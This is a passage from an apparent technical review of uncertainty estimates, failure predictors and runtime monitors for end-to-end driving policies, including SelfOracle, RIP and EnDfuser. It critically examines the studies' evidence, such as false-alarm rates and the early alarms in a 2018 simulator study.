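The failures in this dataset probably favoured the predictor. The driving network went wrong most often at intersections, partly because its input included no route to show which way the driver meant to turn. This uncertainty is aleatoric, since more recordings of the same intersection would still show some drivers turning and others going straight. The spread of dropout outputs mainly measures epistemic uncertainty, so there is little reason to expect it to rise at intersections, but a failure predictor can learn to raise the alarm whenever one comes into view. Hecker and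 colleagues planned to give the driving network a route next, which would remove many of these failures and perhaps some of the predictor's advantage over dropout. Failures in sharp bends, congested traffic and streets full of pedestrians are a better test of a separate predictor.

The test also used only recorded drives, where errors cannot accumulate, and "failure" meant a departure from what one human driver did, not a crash. A driver who slows down 5 km/h more than the network would have may simply be cautious.

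The evaluation counted every scene handed to the human as safe, which assumes that people take over instantly and never make mistakes. An alarm a quarter of a second before the failure counted as much as one 2 seconds before it. The ranking method also helped the predictor, because it picked the riskiest scenes from the whole test set, whereas a car on the road must judge each scene as it arrives. Dropout had the same advantages, so they cast more doubt on the size of the safety gain than on which method performed better. Hecker and colleagues add that it is often hard to tell why the predictor rates a scene as hazardous, so the driver gets an alarm without an explanation.

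### A classifier that hands over to an expert

A similar predictor had already worked in closed loop, as a training aid. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) built on DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell had proposed to remedy compounding errors. In DAgger, the learned policy drives and an expert supplies the correct action for each situation it gets into. Engineers add these examples to the dataset, retrain the policy and repeat. The policy learns to recover from its own mistakes, but the expert must label a great many situations, and a weak policy may crash before it reaches any it could learn from.

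SafeDAgger, Zhang and Cho's version of DAgger, adds a classifier, called a safety policy, that predicts whether the learned policy's action would differ too much from the expert's. The learned policy drives while the predicted difference is small, and otherwise the expert drives. The car can then go much further without crashing, so the drive yields more varied examples, and the engineers query the expert less often. Without the classifier, a person would have to decide when to step in.

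Bicer, Alizadeh and colleagues (2020) made calls to the expert more selective in *Sample Efficient Interactive End-to-End Deep Learning for Self-Driving Cars*. Their algorithm calls the expert only on segments of a drive where it finds that the policy performs weakly. In simulation, it produced significantly better driving than SafeDAgger from the same number of expert examples.

SafeDAgger shows that a learned classifier can switch control between a driving policy and an expert. The expert is always attentive and can take over instantly, so the handover is far easier than one to a driver who has been reading. Each round of training also changes the policy, so a classifier trained on the old policy's errors has to be retrained.

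### Monitoring the camera images

An input monitor avoids the need for past failures altogether. SelfOracle, which Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe, learns only from normal driving. Its core is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a much shorter code and then tries to rebuild the image from it. Because the code is short, the autoencoder has to exploit regularities in its training images. It rebuilds a sunny road well after training on sunny roads, and does badly on the same road in heavy rain at night. With x for the original image, x′ for the rebuilt one and N for the number of pixel values, the reconstruction error is

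$$e=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-x'_i)^2 .$$

SelfOracle's developers set the threshold by fitting a gamma distribution, a skewed bell curve for positive quantities, to the errors from normal driving. Grewal and colleagues later set their uncertainty threshold from a distribution fitted to normal driving too. In the SelfOracle developers' worked example, the curve has shape 15 and rate 392, which gives an average error of 0.038. Allowing 5% false alarms puts the threshold at about 0.056, and allowing 1% puts it at about 0.065. SelfOracle averages the error over the latest few images so that a single odd frame doesn't set off the alarm.

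Stocco and Calzana consider this design practical because it works with any driving network, requires no change to it and does not depend on softmax probabilities, which they consider unreliable. They tested it with three steering networks, including PilotNet, in a simulator from the online school Udacity. Each network first learned to drive several laps of three tracks in good conditions without crashing. The researchers then ran 72 two-lap simulations, most with darkness, rain, snow or fog that grew and faded over a minute. An alarm counted as correct if it sounded in a window of about 3 seconds that ended more than 4 seconds before the car crashed or left the road.

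With the 5% threshold, the best version predicted 405 of 526 failures, or 77%. It also gave false alarms in 12% of the safe windows in unusual conditions and 4.6% of the safe windows in normal conditions. The paper's introduction reports a 1% false alarm rate alongside the 77%, but the detailed results give these higher rates. Precision was 28%, so more than two in three alarms were false, even though the test included many crashes. The 1% threshold cut false alarms in normal driving to 0.2%, but only 56% of failures were predicted. DeepRoad, an earlier method for checking input images, predicted 33% at the 5% threshold in the researchers' reimplementation.

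The claim that SelfOracle predicts failures up to 6 seconds ahead comes from moving the window further back from the crash. Performance declined only slightly, which surprised the researchers. They warn that the tracks may explain this, because the injected conditions were designed to grow steadily more unusual. If rain thickens for half a minute before the car leaves the road, a monitor that reacts to rain will raise an alarm well before the crash, and it would do so even if the car stayed on the road. The 6-second result is therefore weak evidence that SelfOracle can give early warning of sudden dangers, such as a pedestrian stepping out.

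In the SelfOracle study, nothing in the simulator acted on the alarm. *DeepGuard* (Hussain, Ali and Hong, 2021) connected a similar autoencoder to automatic responses that slow the car, apply the emergency brake or disengage the automated mode. In the same simulator, these responses prevented 89% of the failures the monitor predicted. The benefit came from the car's own reaction, as in the obstacle test by Michelmore and colleagues.

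### Reading what the policy attends to

ThirdEye, a later tool from some of SelfOracle's developers, examines the policy as well as the image. For each frame, it computes an attention map showing how strongly each part of the image influenced the steering command. On a familiar road, the map might highlight the lane edges. If it highlights trees or sky instead, the policy may be steering by the wrong cues. ThirdEye reduces each map to a single score, such as its average intensity, the change since the previous frame, or the error of an autoencoder trained on normal maps. As in SelfOracle, the alarm sounds when the score leaves the range seen in normal driving. ThirdEye needs access to the driving network's internals but no examples of failure. Grewal and colleagues later compared both tools with deep ensembles.

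In *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019) had already trained a failure predictor on such maps, which they call saliency maps. They trained PilotNet on 54,000 images and computed a map for each frame. They then trained a second network with the same design to predict PilotNet's steering error from the map alone. They made the maps with a weakly trained PilotNet because a good one makes too few errors for the predictor to learn from.

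Mohseni and colleagues counted a steering error of 5° as a failure and compared maps of the policy's attention with ordinary camera images as input to the predictor. In gentle curves, where the steering wheel turned less than 30°, the predictor caught 42% of the failures from the maps and 18% from the images. When the wheel turned between 60° and 90°, it caught 68% from either input. The gap in gentle curves suggests that the policy's attention contains information about its errors that is harder to extract from the image. However, the comparison doesn't include false alarm rates, and a predictor that flagged every frame would have caught every failure. The researchers call their results preliminary.

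### Checking the plan before the robot moves

Some recent work uses large general-purpose models as the checker. *AURA* (Ma, He et al., 2026) describes a navigation system for sidewalk delivery robots, which people often operate or supervise remotely. The robot's policy outputs a short future path, and a judgement module checks the path before the robot follows it. The module can let the robot proceed, pass a human instruction to the policy or trigger a full human takeover.

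The module makes two checks. First, it projects the planned path, widened to the size of the robot, onto the camera image, where a separate vision model has marked all impassable areas. If more than 10% of the projected path overlaps these areas, the module flags a need for takeover. Second, it gives a large vision-language model two pictures, one with the planned path and one with the path a human operator took, and asks it to answer yes or no to whether the operator should step in.

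The overlap check has an advantage over everything described so far because it looks for a specific danger in the plan itself. It would reject a confident plan to drive into a wall and accept an uncertain choice between two clear paths. A robot driving alone could not make the comparison with the human's path, because it would not have that path. Ma and colleagues could make it because they ran the module on 29 recorded scenarios, to estimate how much human help different navigation systems would need. They did not measure how often the module was right. In their real-world trial, over about 2.8 km of sidewalk routes, human supervisors kept the robot safe.

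### The reply from the uncertainty side

Defenders of uncertainty-based triggers can answer that a failure predictor has to learn from failures, and that nobody has recorded the most dangerous ones. Stocco and Calzana make the same point in arguing for their input monitor. They write that unexpected conditions are by definition unknown at training time, since engineers would otherwise have used them to train a better driving network.

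Labels for training a failure predictor are not so scarce. Hecker and colleagues obtained theirs from ordinary human driving, without any crashes, and openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, includes a predictor of when its driver will disengage it. Wang and colleagues computed theirs from how close each planned path came to obstacles and road edges. New kinds of failure are a harder problem. Hecker and colleagues trained and tested their predictor on parts of the same dataset, so the study does not show how well it would work on roads unlike those. A failure predictor is itself a neural network, and in an unfamiliar scene its prediction of "safe" is as much an extrapolation as the policy's steering.

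Hecker and colleagues used a third of their data to train a predictor of the driving network's errors, though the same recordings could have improved the driving network itself. They argue that predicting a failure is easier than predicting the correct manoeuvre, which would justify this use of the data. SafeDAgger avoids the choice because it also trains the policy on the situations its classifier flags.

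A different objection to input monitors is that they ignore how the policy interprets the image. The SelfOracle results illustrate this. The researchers used the same monitor with all three steering networks (PilotNet, Epoch and Chauffeur), and the table gives its results at the 5% threshold in strange conditions.

| Steering network | Failures to announce | Announced | False alarms | Precision |
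|---|---|---|---|---|
| PilotNet | 196 | 76% | 304 | 33% |
| Epoch | 209 | 76% | 331 | 32% |
| Chauffeur | 121 | 81% | 392 | 20% |

Chauffeur failed less often, but the monitor reacted just as strongly to rain and darkness, so more of its alarms were false. A monitor that reacts to unfamiliar weather becomes less useful as the policy gets better at handling that weather. A good uncertainty estimate should instead fall as the policy improves.

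A reconstruction error averaged over the whole image can also miss small objects. Suppose a pedestrian covering 1% of the image appears in a frame with the average error of 0.038. To reach the threshold of 0.056, the error on the pedestrian's pixels would have to rise by about 1.8 per pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the squared error on a pixel cannot exceed 1, so even a complete failure to reconstruct the pedestrian would not trigger the alarm. Such a monitor most easily detects darkness, rain, snow and fog, because they alter most of the image at once.

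These objections count against using either kind of monitor alone, but they don't rule out combining the two, as Wang and colleagues propose. A combined alarm sounds when either check fails, so it catches more failures but also produces the false alarms of both, which can be numerous. In the simulations where other traffic reacted to the car, a threshold low enough for their uncertainty estimate to catch 95% of collisions also flagged, on average, 58% of the cases without a collision.

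## The case for letting the car act on its uncertainty itself

A person may respond to an alarm too slowly or not be there at all. Some researchers therefore want the car itself to respond when its policy is uncertain, either by choosing a more cautious path or by starting an automatic fallback such as slowing down. The obstacle test by Michelmore and colleagues supports this view, since the gain in safety came from the car's own braking.

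### Planning for the worst-case network

McAllister and Gal argued in 2017 for carrying uncertainty through to the car's decisions, and later helped build a planner that does so. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) call it robust imitative planning (RIP) in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* A distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the roads the car later drives on.

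RIP uses an ensemble of networks, each of which learns from its own random resample of an expert's driving. The networks do not output steering commands. Given a scene x and a candidate path y, network k returns a score, $\log q_k(y\mid x)$, which is higher the more likely the expert would be to drive that path in that scene. The planner rates each path by the lowest score any network gives it, then takes the path whose lowest score is highest:

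$$y^*=\arg\max_y\ \min_k\ \log q_k(y\mid x).$$

The full formula adds a term that favours paths ending near the next point on the route. To find the best path, the planner starts from a rough one and shifts its points in small steps that raise the score. Filos and colleagues also tried choosing from a list of 64 typical paths from the training data. This was 20 times faster but noticeably worse on unfamiliar roads, probably because none of the 64 suited those roads. A conventional controller then turns the chosen path into steering, throttle and braking.

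Suppose three networks were trained only on straight roads and right-angle turns, and the car reaches a roundabout. One candidate path goes straight across the central island and the other goes around it. The scores below are invented.

| | Across the island | Around the island |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | −1 | −4 |
| Network 2 | −1 | −5 |
| Network 3 | −9 | −4 |
| Highest score | −1 | −4 |
| Average score | −3.7 | −4.3 |
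| Lowest score | −9 | −5 |
| Variance of the scores | 14.2 | 0.2 |

The scores are natural logarithms, so network 1 rates the path across the island about 20 times as likely as the path around it. A car would hit the island if it followed network 1 or 2 alone, the majority, or the average. RIP compares −9 with −5 and chooses the path around the island.

The variance in the last row is RIP's measure of epistemic uncertainty about a path. It is large for the path across the island but small for the path the car takes, so an alarm based on the chosen path would not go off. A takeover trigger would request a takeover whenever the networks disagreed about the scene, but RIP can continue without a human if the scene contains a path to which every network gives a reasonably good score.

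The drawback is that any single network can rule out a path. If network 3 were wrong and gave −9 to the only sensible path, the car would choose a worse one. When an ensemble might contain a network that scores paths too low, Filos and colleagues suggest a softer rule, such as averaging the lowest few scores instead of using only the lowest.

### Unfamiliar roads in CARNOVEL

To test RIP, the researchers built CARNOVEL, a set of unfamiliar driving tasks in the CARLA simulator. The networks learned from drives by CARLA's rule-based autopilot in one simulated town. They then had to drive through sharp or shallow turns, a busy town, hills and roundabouts, with ten runs in each of 27 scenes. A run succeeded only if the car reached its destination without a collision or traffic violation.

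| Planner | Abnormal turns | Busy town | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 74.3% | 47.1% | 70.0% | 20.0% |
| Ensemble, highest score | 68.6% | 50.9% | 75.0% | 6.0% |
| Ensemble, average score | 84.3% | 64.5% | 97.5% | 38.0% |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 87.1% | 62.7% | 87.5% | 42.0% |

The single-network planner had solved almost every route in CARLA's standard test but scored 20% on roundabouts, so that test is a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar roads. The planner in the second row also uses an ensemble, but it rates each path by its most favourable network and does no better overall than a single network, so the benefit comes from how the planner combines the scores.

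Averaging did better in the busy town and on hills, and the worst-case rule did better in turns and roundabouts. These differences are small compared with the reported standard errors, which reach 23 percentage points for averaging in the busy town, so the results do not show that the planner has to assume the worst. Even the worst-case rule failed in 58% of the roundabout runs, so a car using it would still need some other protection.

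Filos and colleagues also tested whether disagreement among the networks could predict crashes. They collected 50 crashes for each planner and recorded its uncertainty 4 seconds before impact. They judged RIP's variance a useful detector, whereas the single network's likelihood score could not detect the crashes. This agrees with the general argument for ensembles, but they present the result only as a plot, without a detection rate or a false alarm rate. The two planners also crashed in different scenes, so the comparison is not fully controlled.

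### Asking an expert and learning from the answer

Sometimes the networks disagree even about the best available path. For these cases Filos and colleagues propose AdaRIP, an adaptive version of RIP. After choosing a path $y^*$, the car calculates the variance of its scores,

$$u(y^*)=\mathrm{Var}_k\big[\log q_k(y^*\mid x)\big],$$

and asks an expert for a path if the variance exceeds a threshold. The car follows the expert's path, stores it together with the scene, and immediately retrains the ensemble on the stored examples. Engineers set the threshold beforehand on separate data so that the car misses no more than a chosen share of failures.

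With a threshold of 5, the car in the roundabout example would drive around the island without asking, because the variance of that path is only 0.2. If roadworks closed the way around and left the path across the island as the best-scoring option, its variance of 14.2 would trigger a request.

On the CARNOVEL tasks where RIP had done worst, success rose with the number of expert examples. The expert was CARLA's autopilot, which responds immediately, while a human driver might not. Filos and colleagues recognise that the car could switch to a safe default policy instead of asking the expert, but it would then get no example to learn from.

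Learning while driving creates other difficulties. Networks trained on a few new examples can lose older skills, which is called catastrophic forgetting, and AdaRIP may need many examples before it improves. The researchers left both problems open. Each update also produces an untested policy, and a threshold set for the old ensemble may not suit the new one. Operators could avoid this by collecting the experts' answers and retraining between drives, as in DAgger.

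### Uncertainty inside current planners

More recent planners use uncertainty in a different way. They recognise the road and other vehicles as intermediate steps within one trained system, and several now estimate how accurate those steps are. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *UncAD*, do this for the map that a driving network draws of its surroundings from camera images. For each coordinate of a map point, the network predicts a position μ and a scale b, which represents the typical size of its error. With p for the true position, training minimises

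$$\log(2b)+\frac{|p-\mu|}{b}.$$

The second term heavily penalises a large error combined with a small b, and the first keeps the network from predicting a huge b everywhere. If predictions for one kind of point are off by a distance e on average, the sum is smallest at b = e. The scale b should therefore be large for a lane edge in heavy rain and small for one in plain view. This is aleatoric uncertainty, because it describes noise in what the cameras can show.

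UncAD's planner proposes several paths and discards those that cross areas where the map's boundaries are uncertain or that are likely to cause a collision. Adding it to VAD, an existing planner, reduced the collision rate from 0.23% to 0.17% and the rate of leaving the drivable area from 1.39% to 0.80%. Much of the second improvement came from estimating map uncertainty, which alone cut that rate by 27%. These figures come from nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, so no car drove the planned paths.

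*UniUncer* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to moving road users. Its network predicts a position and a scale for the corners and centre of each vehicle, as well as for the map. A gate uses these estimates to adjust how much weight the planner gives to the recent past, such as the car's earlier speeds. Added to the planner SparseDrive, UniUncer reduced the average path error on nuScenes by 7%, from 0.61 to 0.57 metres. On a difficult part of NAVSIM v2, a benchmark that combines recorded scenes with synthetic views, it raised another planner's score by 10.8%, from 25.9 to 28.7 out of 100.

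On NAVSIM v2, the uncertainty estimates for moving objects raised the score to 26.7, and the gate added the other 2 points, which were most of the gain. On nuScenes, estimating uncertainty for moving objects alone reduced the planned path's average distance from the human's path to 0.57 metres but raised the collision rate from 0.08% to 0.11%.

The complete UniUncer system lowered the collision rate only slightly, from the 0.08% that Gao and colleagues report for plain SparseDrive to 0.07%. Yang and colleagues had reported 0.10% for plain SparseDrive on the same dataset, so the two baseline figures differ by more than UniUncer's gain.

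*Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Wintel, Høeg and colleagues, 2025) presents EnDfuser, which estimates uncertainty about the driving itself. It uses a diffusion model, a network that starts with random noise and removes it in steps until a plausible path remains. EnDfuser starts from 128 different samples of noise to produce 128 two-second paths for the same scene. The car follows one of the paths, and the variance of their speeds is its measure of uncertainty. If the variance exceeds 0.4, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.3 km/h, the car brakes to a stop. EnDfuser runs at 29 frames a second, compared with 33 for the planner it builds on.

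On LAV, a CARLA benchmark in two towns absent from the training data, this rule raised the driving score from 76.4 to 78.1 out of 100 and reduced collisions with vehicles from 0.37 to 0.32 per kilometre. The gain in score is small compared with the variation of 4 or 5 points between runs. To check whether the car had merely benefited from driving more slowly, Wintel and colleagues also tested reducing its speed by a fixed amount. This improved the score about as much, but more runs exceeded their time limit, which suggests that the rule slows the car at better moments.

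None of these gains shows that an uncertainty estimate rises before a crash. Learning to predict b could improve a network's perception, and a gate could make better use of past speeds, even if b never rose before the planner's mistakes. Testing this requires comparing estimates made before crashes with estimates made during safe driving. Gao and colleagues leave epistemic uncertainty to future work.

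Wintel and colleagues came closer to such a test by examining the 100 most uncertain scenes in a full run of Longest6, a CARLA benchmark with longer routes and denser traffic. In 83 of them the car was interacting with other road users, and in the other 17 they could see no cause for the uncertainty. Only 7 of the 100 scenes contained a collision, and 9 more contained other unsafe behaviour. They also report that EnDfuser failed to anticipate some dangerous situations. EnDfuser's variance mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, so it can be high simply because waiting and driving on are both reasonable.

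### When a driverless taxi asks for help

Driverless taxis already have to decide when to slow down, stop or ask for help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the company has 3,000 cars and about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time, or one for every 43 cars. The assistants do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. A car sends a request, an assistant answers, and the car can follow or reject the advice.

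The requests concern situations that are hard to interpret. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of unusually arranged traffic cones, where the car might send a question about which lane they close. To answer, the assistant can view live camera images and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video. In the most complex cases, the assistant can propose a path. The car keeps evaluating the scene while it waits, and Waymo reports that the car resolves the vast majority of such situations without help.

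The car may also stop, with or without advice, if it calculates that stopping is safest. Waymo has told passengers that the car will pull over or, if necessary, stop in the road. Waymo promises that if the car cannot continue, roadside staff will arrive within a few minutes and drive it.

None of these descriptions mentions a measure of the driving model's uncertainty as the trigger for a request or a stop. They refer instead to ambiguous situations and the safest course of action. Waymo may well use such a measure internally, but its published accounts are not evidence that its taxis use the methods in the research literature.

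Changing Lanes, a newsletter, reports that the American operator Zoox takes a similar approach to Waymo, while Baidu and WeRide in China use teleoperation, in which staff drive the car remotely. Teleoperation is a real takeover, so it depends on how quickly the remote driver reacts and on the connection. Waymo gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds, before anyone has begun to understand the scene. Remote advice suits a stationary or slow-moving car, because a few extra seconds matter less there.

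### The risk of stopping

Critics of automatic fallbacks object that stopping can itself be dangerous. A car that halts in a fast lane may be hit from behind, and one that halts in a narrow street may block an ambulance. The earlier rule for braking, pL > c, treated it as a nuisance with a fixed cost c. If stopping can itself cause a collision, with probability s, it is the better choice only if

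$$(p-s)L>c .$$

The risk of stopping may be close to zero on a quiet street, but on a motorway it may exceed the risk of driving on, and then stopping is wrong however uncertain the policy is. The spread of a network's outputs measures neither risk, so stopping the car when the spread passes a fixed threshold won't work everywhere. The threshold will be too low on some roads and too high on others.

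EnDfuser's results on Longest6 show that stopping has drawbacks even in simulation. The braking rule reduced collisions with vehicles from 1.10 to 1.02 per kilometre, but more runs exceeded their time limit, and the overall score fell slightly, from 62.6 to 61.9. However, Wintel and colleagues report that the variance exceeded 0.4 in fewer than 0.001% of about 700,000 frames, which would be fewer than seven frames. Braking so rarely could hardly have changed the results, so either the percentage is wrong or much of the difference is noise.

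A real racing car has shown the same tendency to stop too often. Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles*, added a network that classifies the track ahead as straight or as one of six kinds of bend. The rest of the car's software is modular, so this did not test an end-to-end policy. The car drove at full speed while the entropy of the classification was below 2.2 bits, slowed in three steps above that, and cut the throttle at 2.6. The maximum entropy for seven classes is about 2.8 bits, so at 2.6 the classifier rates all seven as almost equally likely.

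On a track with fallen and randomly placed cones, the car slowed for most of the run and often came close to stopping. That was sensible, but the car also nearly stopped in tighter sections of an ordinary track. The classifier classified about 76% of ordinary test images correctly, so some needless braking was to be expected. The researchers compared requested and actual speeds, which shows that the control worked but not whether it prevented any mistakes.

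Defenders of automatic action can reply that stopping should be the last resort. RIP first searches for a safer path, and the racing car reduced its speed in stages. A car can also ask for remote advice while moving, as Waymo's do, and choose a place to pull over. Slowing down gives the car more time to do these things and reduces the harm if a collision happens. This reply is convincing for city streets, where lower speeds are normal, but weaker for motorways, where a slow car is a hazard to others.

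Remote help has its own limits once the car has stopped. *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (Axios, 2026) describes a shooting as exposing the limits of remote supervision when vehicles or the public need urgent intervention. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2026) argues that the robotaxi and its remote assistant should be judged on whether they are acceptably safe in combination. By that standard, the safety of a stop depends on the help that follows it.

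### A faulty estimate with no outside check

A second objection is that the uncertainty estimate can be wrong. If all the networks in an ensemble rate a dangerous path highly, RIP will take it, and because their scores are similar, the variance will be low and AdaRIP will not request help. The planner can make this worse because it searches many paths for the one with the highest score, so it tends to find paths that the networks overrate. An attentive safety driver might notice the mistake, but a car that acts on its own estimate has no safety driver to do so.

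Waymo's remote assistants would not help when a car misreads a scene without detecting any ambiguity, because nothing would prompt the car to send them a request.

Handing over to a person does not solve this problem either if the same estimate triggers the handover. The car needs a separate check on its chosen path, such as the overlap check that Ma and colleagues used for sidewalk robots. The check must be able to brake the car regardless of the planner's uncertainty, and it should use different sensors or software from the planner, because otherwise both may miss the same obstacle.

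## Does uncertainty rise before a crash?

An uncertainty alarm can alert the driver or apply the brakes, but neither helps unless uncertainty rises before the policy fails. In 2018, Michelmore and colleagues measured a driving policy's uncertainty in the seconds before crashes in simulation. They found that it rose, but called their results preliminary.

### The 2018 simulator study

The car drove at about 15 mph (24 km/h) in the Udacity simulator. The training data were 24,496 images from the car's front centre camera. Udacity supplied about a third of them, and the researchers recorded the rest. They held back a random fifth for testing and doubled the data by mirroring each image and reversing its steering angle. They trained two versions of PilotNet, one that outputs a steering angle and one that chooses among 200 classes of angle. Each network processed every image 128 times with dropout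 on, at about six images a second.

Neither network drove well. The angle network crashed about twice a lap, and the class network once or not at all. The class network chose the correct class for 67% of the test images, though many of its wrong choices were only a few classes away from the correct one.

The researchers used predictive variance for the angle network. For the class network, they computed mutual information, predictive entropy and the variation ratio, which is the share of passes that predict a class other than the most common one. If 96 of the 128 passes predict the same class, the variation ratio is 0.25.

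They first checked whether uncertainty is higher when the steering is wrong. On 200 random test images, they drew a straight line from the car in the direction of the chosen steering angle, about as long as the car travels in 3 seconds. If the line ended off the road, they labelled the image unsafe. For telling unsafe images from safe ones, the angle network's variance had an AUC of 0.64, which they considered only slightly better than guessing, and the class network's mutual information had an AUC of 0.77. With a mutual information threshold of 0.612, the alarm went off on 81% of the unsafe images and 28% of the safe ones.

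The straight line is a crude test of steering because perfect steering in a bend could be labelled "unsafe". At 15 mph the car covers about 20 metres in 3 seconds, and in a bend with a radius of 30 metres the road moves sideways by nearly 7 metres over that distance. An ordinary car needs a steering angle of about 5° to follow the bend, but a straight line at 5° moves sideways by less than 2 metres, so it would end about 5 metres outside the bend. The researchers briefly tried a curved line, which would avoid the problem, but their results use the straight one. Amini and colleagues found that uncertainty rises in tight bends, because they are rare in training data, so some of the 0.77 may reflect an ability to recognise bends.

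The second test used crashes that occurred in the simulator. For each crash, the researchers compared the uncertainty 1 to 6 seconds beforehand with values from normal driving. Mutual information was again the best measure, and it separated the two groups most clearly at 3 seconds. It was above the 0.501 threshold 3 seconds before 73% of crashes, and in 28% of the comparison cases from normal driving.

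For each of the first five crashes, they also listed when mutual information first passed the threshold and when it reached its clearest peak.

| Crash | First alarm before the crash | Clearest peak before the crash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 s | 3.0 s |
| 2 | 7.5 s | 5.17 s |
| 3 | 7.0 s | 2.7 s |
| 4 | 6.5 s | 1.17 s |
| 5 | 6.7 s | 4.5 s |

Michelmore and colleagues concluded that mutual information is a promising predictor of crashes, and that the roughly 3 seconds between its peak and the crash could be enough time to act. In the table, every crash had an alarm at least 3.5 seconds ahead, which at first sight looks even better.

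### Why an early first alarm is weak evidence

An alarm that goes off in 28% of safe frames will soon go off whether or not a crash is coming. Three seconds of driving contain 18 frames. If the frames were independent, the probability that at least one safe frame passed the threshold would be

$$1-(1-0.28)^{18}\approx 0.997 .$$

The frames are not independent, because at 15 mph the car moves only about 1.1 metres between them, so neighbouring images look alike and tend to have similar uncertainty. The 99.7% therefore illustrates the high end of the range. The table shows how the probability depends on the number of independent chances in 3 seconds.

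| Independent chances in 3 seconds | Probability of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 28% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 6 | 86% |
| 18 | 99.7% |

Even if the alarm had only one independent chance per second to go off, it would go off in 90% of 7-second stretches of safe driving. An alarm in the 7 seconds before a crash is therefore close to what a signal unrelated to crashes would produce.

The time of the first alarm also depends on how far back the search goes. If frames were independent, the first alarm would come on average 0.6 seconds after the search begins. A search that started 8 seconds before each crash would usually find a first alarm about 7.4 seconds before the crash, and one that started 20 seconds before would usually find it at about 19. Michelmore and colleagues do not state where their search began. Four of their five first alarms came between 6.5 and 7.5 seconds before the crash,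 which is compatible with a noisy signal and a search that began about 8 seconds before the crash.

Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, give a real example of an uninformative alarm that seems to work. They tested several monitors on recent driving policies in CARLA and counted a failure as predicted if at least one alarm sounded in the 2 seconds before it. On a policy called DriveTransformer, a monitor that compares the planned path with the predicted movements of other vehicles had an AUC of 0.496, no better than guessing. At a threshold that allowed alarms in up to 5% of safe frames, it flagged 4.6% of the frames before failures, but it still counted as predicting 32% of the failures. The 2018 alarm had a false positive rate more than five times as high and more time to go off.

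The peaks in the five-crash table have a similar weakness, because uncertainty has a highest point in any stretch of driving, whether or not it ends in a crash. While the car is driving, a peak can be identified only after uncertainty has fallen again. Showing that the peaks are linked to the crashes would have required checking for equally clear peaks in crash-free stretches of the same length.

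### What remains of the 2018 result

The comparison at 3 seconds is better evidence than the table because it uses one fixed moment rather than the best of many. High mutual information was about 2.6 times as common 3 seconds before a crash as in normal driving (73% against 28%). If uncertainty were unrelated to crashes, the two percentages should have been about equal.

Gaps in the paper make it hard to know how far to trust the difference. The researchers do not say how many crashes they recorded. If there were 15, 73% would mean 11 of them, and a 95% confidence interval would run from about 48% to 89%. They chose the threshold and the 3-second mark from the same data that gave the 73%, and report no test on new crashes. Picking the best result from several time points and measures usually overstates how well it will hold up on new data. They also do not say whether the five-crash table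 uses the threshold of 0.501 or the 0.612 from the test on still images. The lower threshold would produce earlier first alarms. Both thresholds had a false positive rate of 28% on their own data, so the calculation above roughly applies to either.

I'd expect location to matter too, since a car on a looped track probably crashes mostly in the difficult places.

 

Normal driving includes long easy stretches, so uncertainty could be higher before crashes simply because it is higher in hard bends, including those the car gets through safely. The class network completed some laps without crashing, so the researchers could have compared safe and failed passes through the same bend, but they do not report doing so. Grewal and colleagues later compared uncertainty alarms on a much larger set of 265 failures.

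### Failures that uncertainty can and cannot announce

Whether uncertainty should rise before a crash depends on what causes the crash. The sampled networks' outputs can differ more in unfamiliar scenes. If a car trained on motorways turns onto a dirt track, its uncertainty should rise, possibly well before anything goes wrong.

Slow drift off course should have a similar effect, because the images become gradually less familiar. The 2018 car was probably prone to drift because it was trained without the simulator's views from the left and right of the car. Michelmore and colleagues left these out because they barely changed the network's accuracy, but accuracy on recorded images would not have shown their main benefit, which is teaching the car to recover, as NVIDIA did with similar views. The study also mentions no other road users. Its crashes may therefore have been mostly of a kind that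 an uncertainty alarm is well suited to warn of.

If a policy misreads an image, for example by mistaking the white side of a trailer for bright sky, its uncertainty may not rise, because every sampled network may make the same error. This is more likely when dropout affects only the last layers, because every pass then uses the same image features from the earlier layers.

Uncertainty can give little warning of a sudden hazard. Until a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, no image shows them, so no measure computed from the images can rise in response to them. If they appear 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the car reaches them in 1.1 seconds. Even if uncertainty rises immediately, the warning time can't be longer than that. A learned failure predictor has the same limit, unless it has learned that parked vans raise the risk.

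### Closed-loop tests on newer policies

Michelmore and colleagues (2019) trained networks to take the first exit of a roundabout in clear midday weather, then tested them in other weather. The dropout network drove perfectly in the training conditions but failed badly in rain. Its estimated probability of staying safe was 0.87 across the other weathers and 0.58 once rain was included. Uncertainty should have risen in these unfamiliar conditions, but for the roundabout they report only the safety probabilities, not the uncertainty before the car left its safe area. In their obstacle test, mutual information did rise as the car approached a parked vehicle.

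Evidence from a newer planner is much less favourable. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested UniAD, which detects other road users and predicts their movements before planning a path. The tests used NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator that generates realistic camera images from recorded drives and adds a dangerous road user that stands in the way, approaches head-on or comes from the side. The researchers collected 28,025 planned paths from 2,439 runs. About half would have brought the car within a metre of another road user in the next 3 seconds, which they counted as a collision.

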